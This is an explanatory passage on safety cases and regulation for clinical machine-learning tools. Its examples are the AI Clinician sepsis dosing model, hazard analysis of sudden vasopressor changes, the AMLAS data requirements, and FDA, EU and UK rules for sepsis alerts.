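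In the UK, safety cases are mandatory in defence, nuclear power and the railways, and the NHS in England requires them for health software, as Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has asked infusion pump makers for safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how the idea has since spread to developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI.

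### The parts of a safety case

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, is a simple example. The claim might be that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. The context limits the claim to certain drugs, adult patients and trained nurses. The argument links the evidence to the claim. An overdose could come from a mistyped rate, a motor fault or a software fault, and a separate safeguard covers each. The evidence is the test results for each safeguard. Some doubts could defeat the claim, such as the possibility that a nurse will switch off an alarm that sounds too often.

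Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In the usual notation, a diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The AI Clinician is a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis in intensive care. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that no single blood pressure target suits every patient and that the right balance between fluid and vasopressors is still disputed.

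Developers have no correct doses to use as labels, so the AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, which learns from what happened after each decision. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 patients. Every four hours it assigns a patient to one of 750 states, such as low blood pressure with failing kidneys, and picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.

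In Q-learning, a common form of the method, the program estimates a value Q(s, a) for giving dose a to a patient in state s. It goes through the old records and moves each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the number of points earned at this step, s′ is the patient's next state, the maximum is over all doses a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The AI Clinician earned points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost points if not. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a dose leads to a state whose best next dose has a value of 60. The program then moves the value of the first dose towards 59.4. In this way, credit for survival passes back from the end of the record to earlier decisions.

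### Hazards in a dosing model

Jia and colleagues analysed a similar model, a neural network adapted from another group's work. It learned from the same database and also chose between 25 dose combinations. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant went through the planned workflow and asked how each step could go wrong. Using prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", they identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change of dose.

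The team analysed the last of these, a sudden change in vasopressor dose, in detail. The effects of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, change within minutes, so a sudden rise in dose can disturb the heart's rhythm and a sudden drop can damage the kidneys. The team listed 19 possible causes of such a change, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, another patient's test results, unsuitable training data, and a doctor who accepts bad advice from the model.

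They then counted the test patients who had at least one sudden dose change, meaning a difference of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. This is roughly a jump between no drug and the highest dose level.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change (of 2,160) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

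The original model did not account for how its recommendation compared with the previous dose. Jia and colleagues added the change in dose as a feature and introduced a training penalty of λ × max(|change| − 0.75, 0), where λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies only to changes larger than 0.75.

The modified model is much better, but its rate of sudden changes was still nearly three times the doctors'. The team concluded that this met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". If they had set a limit of 5% in advance, the model would have failed. They also found the fault and tested the repair on the same 2,160 patients, so the rate for new patients may be slightly higher than 8%.

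The top claim of the safety case is that the risk from giving fluids and vasopressors "is controlled", since nobody can eliminate it. The argument divides this claim by treatment, into fluids and vasopressors, and then by hazard. Only the branch for sudden dose changes is complete. Diamonds mark the unfinished branches, including everything about fluids.

### Four unsafe decisions

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined the AI Clinician. The team could not define the best treatment, so its clinicians described four decisions that are probably dangerous. The team then searched 984,269 decision points in old records for patients in each situation.

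| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points | Doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

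The AI Clinician made unsafe decisions less often than doctors did in three of the situations. In the third row of the table, the difference could have been due to chance. The team then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points for each unsafe decision. In the earlier example, this would lower the target for the first dose from 59.4 to 29.4.

By the developers' own definition, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of all decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions, and the retrained one still recommended 18,929, or 1.9%. Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with doctors, but only about half of it came from the retraining.

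A penalty makes the model less likely to choose a decision, but the model will still choose it if the expected reward is high enough. The developers could have blocked all four decisions outright, but some patients need unusual treatment. For example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure very high after certain brain haemorrhages. A better rule might require the doctor to confirm an unusual dose and give a reason.

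### What the old records could not prove

The comparison with doctors is less favourable to the model than it looks, because the test can count a doctor's reasonable choice as a mistake. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so they may have judged it harmless. Other untreated patients were dying, and their doctors may have stopped active treatment. The team tried to exclude dying patients but expects that some remained.

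The figures also come from the model's training data, and the significance test treats every decision as independent although one patient contributes many.

More importantly, no doctor used the model to choose doses. Researchers can try to estimate what would have happened from patients whose doses matched the model's recommendations, but the number of such patients falls quickly as decisions accumulate. If a doctor agrees with the model 80% of the time, independently at each decision, they will agree on all 18 decisions over three days for only about 2% of patients.

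Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 0 for the doctors' doses, 99.5 for the original model's and 90 for the retrained model's. If they kept the original AI Clinician's scale, on which survival scores 100 and death scores -100, a value of 0 would mean that half the patients die. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost none do, which no choice of doses could plausibly achieve. The retrained model's lower value is also hard to interpret, because the new penalties reduce the score even if just as many patients survive.

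The team acknowledges that it did not assess patient outcomes and calls its approach "necessary but not sufficient". The study supports the claim that the retrained model recommends these four decisions somewhat less often than Boston doctors made them, but not that patients would be safer. The field still usually lacks evidence of that kind. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a later review, concludes that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective.

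### The six stages of AMLAS

Festor and colleagues followed parts of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces one part of the safety case, and developers return to an earlier stage if they find a fault.

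1. Scoping establishes how the model could contribute to harm and where it will work. For a cancer screening model, this includes whether an independent clinician checks its output.
2. The developers turn the safety needs into requirements they can measure, such as a minimum share of cancers found. Some of these must cover robustness, for example when a sensor fails.
3. Data management sets requirements for the data, then collects the data and checks them.
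4. In model learning, the developers build and compare candidate models and record the reasons for their choices.
5. In verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the chosen model fail, using data the developers have never seen. Jia and colleagues' second test on the same patients would not have qualified.
6. Deployment connects the model to the hospital's systems and monitors whether the assumptions still hold. A silent run belongs here.

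Festor and colleagues skipped the third and sixth stages, although they refer readers to the original AI Clinician paper for details of the data.

### Requirements for the data

Hawkins and colleagues ask for data requirements of four kinds: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Here is how they might apply to a dosing model for a British hospital:

| Kind | Possible requirement | Hazard if the data fail it |
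|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Records come from units that use the same drugs, pumps and treatment targets | The model recommends doses that suit another hospital's patients |
| Completeness | Records cover blood pressures from deep shock to severe hypertension, with and without kidney failure | The model guesses the dose for the most unstable patients |
| Accuracy | In a checked sample, the recorded dose matches what the pump delivered, in the same units | The model learns from a dose ten times too high or too low |
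| Balance | Each dangerous condition occurs often enough, in both men and women, to measure errors | A good average hides overdoses in a small group |

The relevance of the AI Clinician's training records is a problem because they come from Boston and date from 2001 to 2012. Hawkins and colleagues allow American data to be used for a British model if the developers explain how patients, policies and equipment differ and why the data are still valid.

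Completeness means that the data cover the full range of conditions in which the model will be used. For a model of life expectancy in liver failure, the guidance suggests including patients with bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. In micromoles per litre, this is roughly the range in healthy people. Severe liver failure can push bilirubin into the hundreds, so a dataset could meet the requirement without including any patients that ill.

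Covering every range doesn't help with facts that nobody records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath. This loss isn't in the electronic record, so a model may misjudge how much fluid a patient needs, while a doctor at the bedside can see swelling.

As an example of unbalanced training data, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury whose training patients were 93.6% male. In the AI Clinician's data, fewer than one decision point in 1,000 had both low blood pressure and low central venous pressure. Adding more data from typical patients would not make the model's doses for patients in this state more reliable.

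Developers also keep a log of how they collected and changed the data, and justify every requirement they could not meet. The log matters most for missing values, since Hawkins and colleagues cite rates of 30% to 80% in clinical data. In their example, developers of a heart disease model fill in missing blood pressures from the patient's age. In a sepsis model, the same step could fill in a normal blood pressure for a 70-year-old in shock.

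### An argument for leaving out incomplete records

Developers often drop patients with missing data instead of filling in the missing values. Suppose a hospital wants sepsis warnings for adults on its general wards, and the developers drop every admission without a full set of vital signs and a blood count in the first six hours. They claim that this does not hide high-risk patients, and their argument depends on three smaller claims.

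| Smaller claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The excluded patients are not at higher risk | Sepsis, intensive care transfers and deaths among all excluded patients | A higher rate, or many patients whose outcome nobody can trace |
| The model works as well for them | The same test with the exclusion step skipped and the gaps left as they occur on the ward | Clearly lower sensitivity in this group |
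| Staff still check patients who get no prediction | Charts of patients whom the software could not score | Nurses who treat a missing score as a low one |

Suppose the hospital has 20,000 admissions, and skipping the step gives these results:

| Records | Admissions | Sepsis | Cases the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16,000 | 320 | 240 (75%) |
| Incomplete | 4,000 | 200 | 90 (45%) |
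| All | 20,000 | 520 | 330 (63%) |

The claim fails. The excluded patients account for a fifth of admissions but 38% of sepsis cases, perhaps because some deteriorated before anyone could complete the tests. The developers would have reported a sensitivity of 75% when the ward could expect 63%. Leaving out patients without a blood count had a similar effect in Michigan's test of Epic's second model.

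The developers could keep these patients and mark which values are missing, then test again. They could also narrow the claim to patients with complete records, but then someone has to show that nurses reliably find sepsis in the others.

### How many cases a strong claim needs

The hospital may want to claim that almost no critical patient goes unnoticed. A model that misses a quarter of sepsis cases cannot support this claim alone, but it might when combined with nurses' routine checks and doctors' rounds. Suppose the hospital reviews n critical patients and finds that the ward missed none.

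If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Critical cases, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate | Patients needed if 2% are critical |
|---|---|---|
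| 30 | about 10% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need seven and a half years without a miss. After a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the hospital needs nearly 240,000 patients. It needs even more because real cases are not fully independent. Constructed test patients can expose a fault much sooner, but they can't show how often it will occur on the ward.

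The limit applies to the AI Clinician too. Only 661 decision points had both low blood pressure and low central venous pressure. Even if the model had made no unsafe recommendations at these points, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe recommendations there would be about 0.5%.

Several safeguards together can support a stronger claim than any one of them. If the model and the nurse each miss 3% of critical patients, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.09% will be missed by both. A hospital could use about 100 cases to show that each misses at most 3%. But their misses are usually related. For example, sepsis without fever is harder for both to recognise, so the hospital also has to check how often they miss the same patient.

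### Staff who trust the model too much or too little

AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. Its companion method, SACE, covers the whole system, including its surroundings and the people who work with it. The current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The University of York describes SACE as an eight-stage process. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its argument is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. It weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as fairness and privacy, links these to the technical evidence, and builds on established safety practice.

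Jia and colleagues' safety case relies on doctors to catch dangerous recommendations, so it needs evidence that they would. The modified model recommended a sudden dose change for 170 patients, while doctors alone made one for 60. Even if doctors made no sudden changes of their own, they would have to reject the model's advice for at least 110 of the 170 patients (65%) to keep the number at 60. With the original model, the figure was 92%.

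Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny, makes such rates hard to achieve. Jia and colleagues therefore have the doctor choose a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then make the final decision. If a doctor first chooses 0.1, sees a recommendation of 0.8 and settles on 0.5, the hospital has a record of how far the advice moved the dose. A simulation could test for automation bias by including some deliberately bad recommendations and checking whether doctors follow them as readily as good ones.

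The team plans to drop the doctor's initial choice once people trust the model. This would remove a safeguard, so evidence collected with that safeguard in place would no longer support the safety case.

Explaining a treatment system's recommendations may not protect patients from bad ones. In the dosing experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations*, intensive care doctors prescribed for patients from a set of 24, sometimes with suggestions from the AI Clinician. The suggestions changed their doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. A hospital shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until someone has shown that doctors use them to reject bad advice.

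Doctors may also ignore the model. This protects patients from its mistakes but denies them its benefits, and a safety case that relies on the model to prevent errors then fails. Trust may depend on the task. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine first steps in sepsis but more open to it for complex decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. The sample is small, but if other clinicians feel the same, they will rely on a model most where its mistakes are hardest to spot.

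### Objections to safety cases

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* lists several criticisms, including confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The usual remedy is to set numerical limits before testing and to pay someone outside the team to look for reasons why the safety claim is false. This costs money, and an outsider who depends on the developer for future work may search less thoroughly.

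Another objection is the amount of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. A small hospital could not write all of them for each model. But careful developers already keep much of this evidence, such as test results and records of how they prepared the data, and a hospital that buys a model can ask for it. The hospital still has to write the part about its own wards. A few pages may be enough for an alert that only prompts a nurse to check a patient, but a system that recommends vasopressor doses needs far more.

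There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Industries that use them also have inspectors, accident investigators and strict training, so a good safety record could be due to any of these. Jia and colleagues offer one reason to think that the work behind a safety case can help. They looked for sudden dose changes because a hazard analysis had identified these as a hazard, and found them for 35% of test patients in a version of an already published model. This is evidence that the hazard analysis was useful, but they might have found the fault without writing a formal argument.

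## What regulators and standards require before clinical use

A hospital can ask for a safety case before it buys a model, but the law sets what the seller must show. Suppose a company has trained the first chapter's ward model on records from five American hospitals and wants to sell it in the United States, Germany and England. The model alerts staff when an adult's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours reaches 10%.

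### When an alert counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance currently in force, interprets the exemption. Software escapes device status only if it meets all four of these conditions:

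- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors or laboratory instruments.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a test result or diagnosis in the patient's record.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The ward model fails the third and fourth conditions. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. The alert fails the third condition because it is a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because a nurse or doctor who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA adds that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on a computer.

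By the same reasoning, a company that sold the qSOFA alert from the Saudi trial to American hospitals would be selling a device, even though the alert uses a simple formula. The time available for the decision matters more than the simplicity of the formula. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if it meets the other conditions. Software that predicts such an event within 24 hours stays under FDA oversight. Frequent measurements also make oversight more likely, because the FDA treats hourly heart rates as a pattern, while it usually treats routine vital signs taken at separate visits as ordinary information.

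This leniency towards slower predictions is new. Under the 2022 version of the guidance, risk scores and disease probabilities counted towards classifying software as a medical device, as an FDA graphic from that time shows. Time-critical outputs did too, and they still do.

The company decides whether its software meets the conditions for the exemption, so the FDA may never see software that the company considers exempt. The guidance is not binding, though the law behind it is.

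### What the FDA wants to know about the data

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. Developers should also report the validation results and tell the user when an input is missing or unexpected. Developers of a stroke calculator trained on the Kaggle table could not honestly follow these recommendations.

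Software trained on a large dataset can still count as a device. In another of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the FDA still considers the software a device, partly because the developer does not explain how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or whether the training and validation data were independent. A doctor who knew that most of the cancers came from one site could suspect that the software relied on a shortcut, as the chest X-ray models did.

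This finished guidance describes what developers should disclose to avoid FDA review, but the guidance on what they should submit for review of an AI device is still a draft from January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft covers performance validation, risk management, bias and labelling. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift after launch. In early 2026 the draft was on the FDA's B-list, its second tier of priorities. On 1 October the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

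In the meantime, the FDA can still demand evidence from the ward model's developer, but the developer is less sure what evidence will satisfy the agency. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists the 2017 guidance among the agency's existing policies.

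### Updates agreed in advance

Hospitals and their patients change, so the company that makes a model will want to refit it. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance, so that the company can make them later without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

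The ward model's plan might allow the company to refit the weights once a year, using the same inputs and the same kinds of patient. It might also require the 95% confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity to lie entirely above 70% before release. A version that finds 228 of 300 new sepsis cases (76%) would pass, because its interval runs from 71% to 81%. A version that finds 76 of 100 has the same sensitivity but would fail, because its interval starts at 68%. The company would therefore have to collect enough cases before each release.

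An update could pass this test and still be unsafe, because the new records partly reflect treatment that the old model prompted, as in the earlier infection example. A plan that allows yearly retraining therefore needs to state how the company will handle outcomes the model influenced. The plan also cannot extend the ward model to children, because that would change the device's intended use.

### Which sepsis tools have clearance

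In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, which it calls the first cleared AI system to monitor patients continuously for the condition. The company says other cleared sepsis products require a clinician to suspect sepsis first. One of these is Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in 2024. The agency has also cleared more general warning systems, such as eCART for ward patients and CLEWICU for intensive care.

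If Bayesian Health was the first to get clearance, then Epic's sepsis model was running in hundreds of hospitals without it, and hospital-built monitors such as Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER were also running without it. Bayesian Health says that continuous sepsis monitors have "historically sat outside FDA oversight". It has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but the FDA's own example leaves little doubt that such alerts are devices.

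Evidence from products used after a doctor suspects sepsis does not apply to a monitor that screens all patients. Bayesian Health puts the sepsis rate at 2% to 4% among hospital patients generally and 20% to 40% among those already suspected of having it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 77% of positive results would be correct if 30% of patients had sepsis, but only 20% would be if 3% did.

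The FDA cleared TREWS, a sepsis tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, through its 510(k) process, though news reports called the decision an approval. For a 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It does not have to prove that the device saves lives. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats the university's claim that TREWS has reduced deaths by nearly 20%. That figure resembles the result of the study discussed earlier, which could not separate the alert's effect from differences between patients.

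In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare would make an add-on payment to hospitals for using the monitor. This gives competitors a financial reason to seek clearance too. But the payment does not confirm the mortality claim, because the monitor has the FDA's Breakthrough designation, and Medicare has let devices with that designation qualify without showing a substantial clinical improvement.

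### The European Union

In Germany, the company needs a certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The ward model would probably be class IIb or III. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices, then examines the company's evidence.

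EU guidance calls for evidence that the model's output is scientifically linked to the disease, that the software calculates it correctly, and that the result is accurate in the intended patients. The FDA's withdrawn guidance had the same structure.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The developer must also document where the data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, what assumptions it made and which gaps remain.

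"Relevant" means the records have to suit the task. Intensive care records include many sepsis cases, but a sepsis model for general wards needs records of patients who get blood tests and nursing checks as rarely as ward patients do.

Several datasets together can be "sufficiently representative", and they don't have to match the German population exactly. The developer must take account of the place and setting where staff will use the model, so data from five American hospitals will probably not be enough without at least a test on European patients. Even data that match the population's percentages can include too few cases to measure performance precisely in a subgroup. If the test data include 2,000 patients over 80 and 4% of them have sepsis, there are only 80 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 60% in this group would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

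The Commission's original proposal required data to be "free of errors" without qualification, and no hospital could have supplied such data. The final wording leaves room for judgement about how much work is reasonable. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, finding the last 50 wrong labels would take almost 13 times as much work as finding the first 285, so the company could reasonably check only a sample of the remaining records. But if it used billing codes knowing that they missed half of all sepsis cases, it would struggle to argue that it had done its best.

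Good training data also cannot make up for a fact that is missing when staff use the model. In *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Sáez describes a 20-year-old student with trouble breathing. She has recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of blood clots, but nobody enters this into the dispatch centre's triage software. The software rates her case as not life-threatening, and she dies of a pulmonary embolism on the way to hospital.

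Under the AI Act, as amended by the 2026 Omnibus, the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, they begin on 2 December 2027, so a company that markets its sepsis model for triage needs to check which date applies. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Until the duties begin, the medical device rules apply without Article 10 of the Act.

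### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows current EU rules, while Great Britain still uses device classes based on older EU law. Those classes put much decision-support software in the lowest class, where companies declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. The MHRA has announced plans to move more software into higher classes, where an outside body checks the evidence. It also accepts EU certificates for now, so the company could use its German paperwork.

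The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme started in 2024 in which companies, the regulator and NHS experts work on problems that existing rules cover poorly, such as how to monitor a model after launch. Taking part does not give a product regulatory approval.

In England the company must also meet DCB0129, a mandatory NHS safety standard for makers of health software. It has to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own use of the software. The company might log a delayed feed of laboratory results, while the hospital might log a ward where night staff cannot receive alerts. Both standards apply even to software that is not a medical device, and neither sets a minimum accuracy. NHS England has begun reviewing both.

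| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the ward model before sale | FDA | Notified body | An outside body, or the company itself in the lowest class |
| Main evidence | Equivalence to an existing device, with performance data | Clinical evaluation | Device file and two safety cases |
| AI-specific rules on training data | Draft guidance | Article 10, from August 2028 | None that are binding |
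| Updates | Change control plan | Notified body reviews significant changes | Device rules and a revised safety case |

None of the three automatically requires a randomised trial, or a test at each hospital that buys the model.

### What four voluntary standards check

Researchers have written their own standards for prediction models and health data. Each is used to check something different, so a study can do well on one and badly on another.

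| Standard | What it checks | A question for the ward model's developers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Whether a paper reports what readers need to know | Does the paper state how you defined sepsis? |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Whether the study's methods could bias its results | Did that definition depend on information the model also used? |
| STANDING Together (2024) | Whether a dataset's documentation shows who is included, who is missing and what biases are likely | Which groups had too few cases for a reliable test? |
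| METRIC (2024) | Whether the data are good enough for their purpose | Are the measurements accurate, recent and consistent between hospitals? |

A study that clearly reports taking its sepsis labels from billing codes meets the TRIPOD+AI item on outcomes, but a PROBAST+AI reviewer would probably rate it at high risk of bias because the codes miss many cases. PROBAST+AI has separate questions for building a model and for testing it, so a reviewer can judge the test sound even if the model was built badly. STANDING Together has 18 recommendations for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them, because a hospital that shares its records cannot foresee every model that others will train on them. METRIC lists 15 aspects of data quality, including how old the data are. None of the four assesses whether patients do better when staff use the model.

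Researchers often fall short of these standards. In a 2021 review of 152 studies of machine learning models, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues used the original PROBAST and rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. The AI versions did not exist yet, but the COVID-19 studies discussed earlier were also poorly reported. A journal can reject a paper that ignores TRIPOD+AI, but this does not stop a company from selling the model.

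### What happened to devices after clearance

The best evidence on failures after authorisation is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which examined 950 AI devices that the US FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6%) a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

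A recall can be for a small software fix, so the 182 recalls are not a count of dangerous products. The association between recalls and missing trials is hard to interpret, because most AI devices reach the market without a trial. The count can also miss faults, because a recall happens only after someone notices one. If an alert misses a patient with sepsis, staff may think the disease came on quickly. The count would exclude software that never went through the FDA, apparently including Epic's first sepsis model.

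Many authorised devices also lack published clinical validation. In a 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found none for 226 of 521 devices (43%), and found randomised trials for only 22. The FDA may have seen unpublished data that a hospital choosing between two products cannot see.

### Too weak or too slow?

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said it imposed conditions without a clear legal basis and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Commissioner Marty Makary said the revised guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these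 substantial changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. Europe has also eased regulation by postponing the AI Act's duties.

The rules do not seem to have kept sepsis alerts away from American patients. Hospitals adopted Epic's model anyway, and HealthDay reports that health systems were using the Johns Hopkins tool from 2023, three years before its clearance. The argument for speed is that if an alert prevents deaths, patients die while its developer prepares the paperwork. Compliance is also harder for small companies and hospitals to afford than it would be for Epic.

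Those who find the rules too weak can cite the same history, since hospitals relied on Epic's first model for years before outsiders tested it. But stricter guidance would have changed little unless the FDA had enforced it.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a new tool is to work. Suppose a tool saves 20 lives a year if it works and causes 5 deaths a year if it does not, and hospitals would use it for ten years. They could start at once and never find out whether it works, or spend the first year on a trial that gives a reliable answer and then use the tool only if it works. If the tool has a 50% chance of working, starting at once saves 75 lives on average and testing first saves 90. If the chance is 80%, starting at once saves 150 and testing first saves 144. Testing first is better whenever the chance is below about 71%, and few prediction models have a record that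 would justify more confidence than that. The example also understates the benefit of testing first, because it assumes that no patient benefits during the trial, although half of them might be treated with the tool.

A third option is to let products onto the market sooner and monitor them more closely. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the FDA is considering this for devices that use generative AI, with periodic retesting and clinician review of sampled outputs. For a sepsis alert, this approach would make sense only if the monitoring could detect harm. Harm may not show up in accuracy scores, as in the radiotherapy example, so the hospital would also need to track deaths against a comparison group.

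Models that hospitals build for themselves fit none of these arrangements well. A university hospital that builds a sepsis model for its own wards has no product to sell and often no staff to prepare an FDA submission, yet its patients face the same risks. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create separate rules for such models at academic medical centres, so that they are neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the idea. Separate rules could require these hospitals to do a silent run, name a person responsible for the model and publish the results, which would cost far less than an FDA submission.
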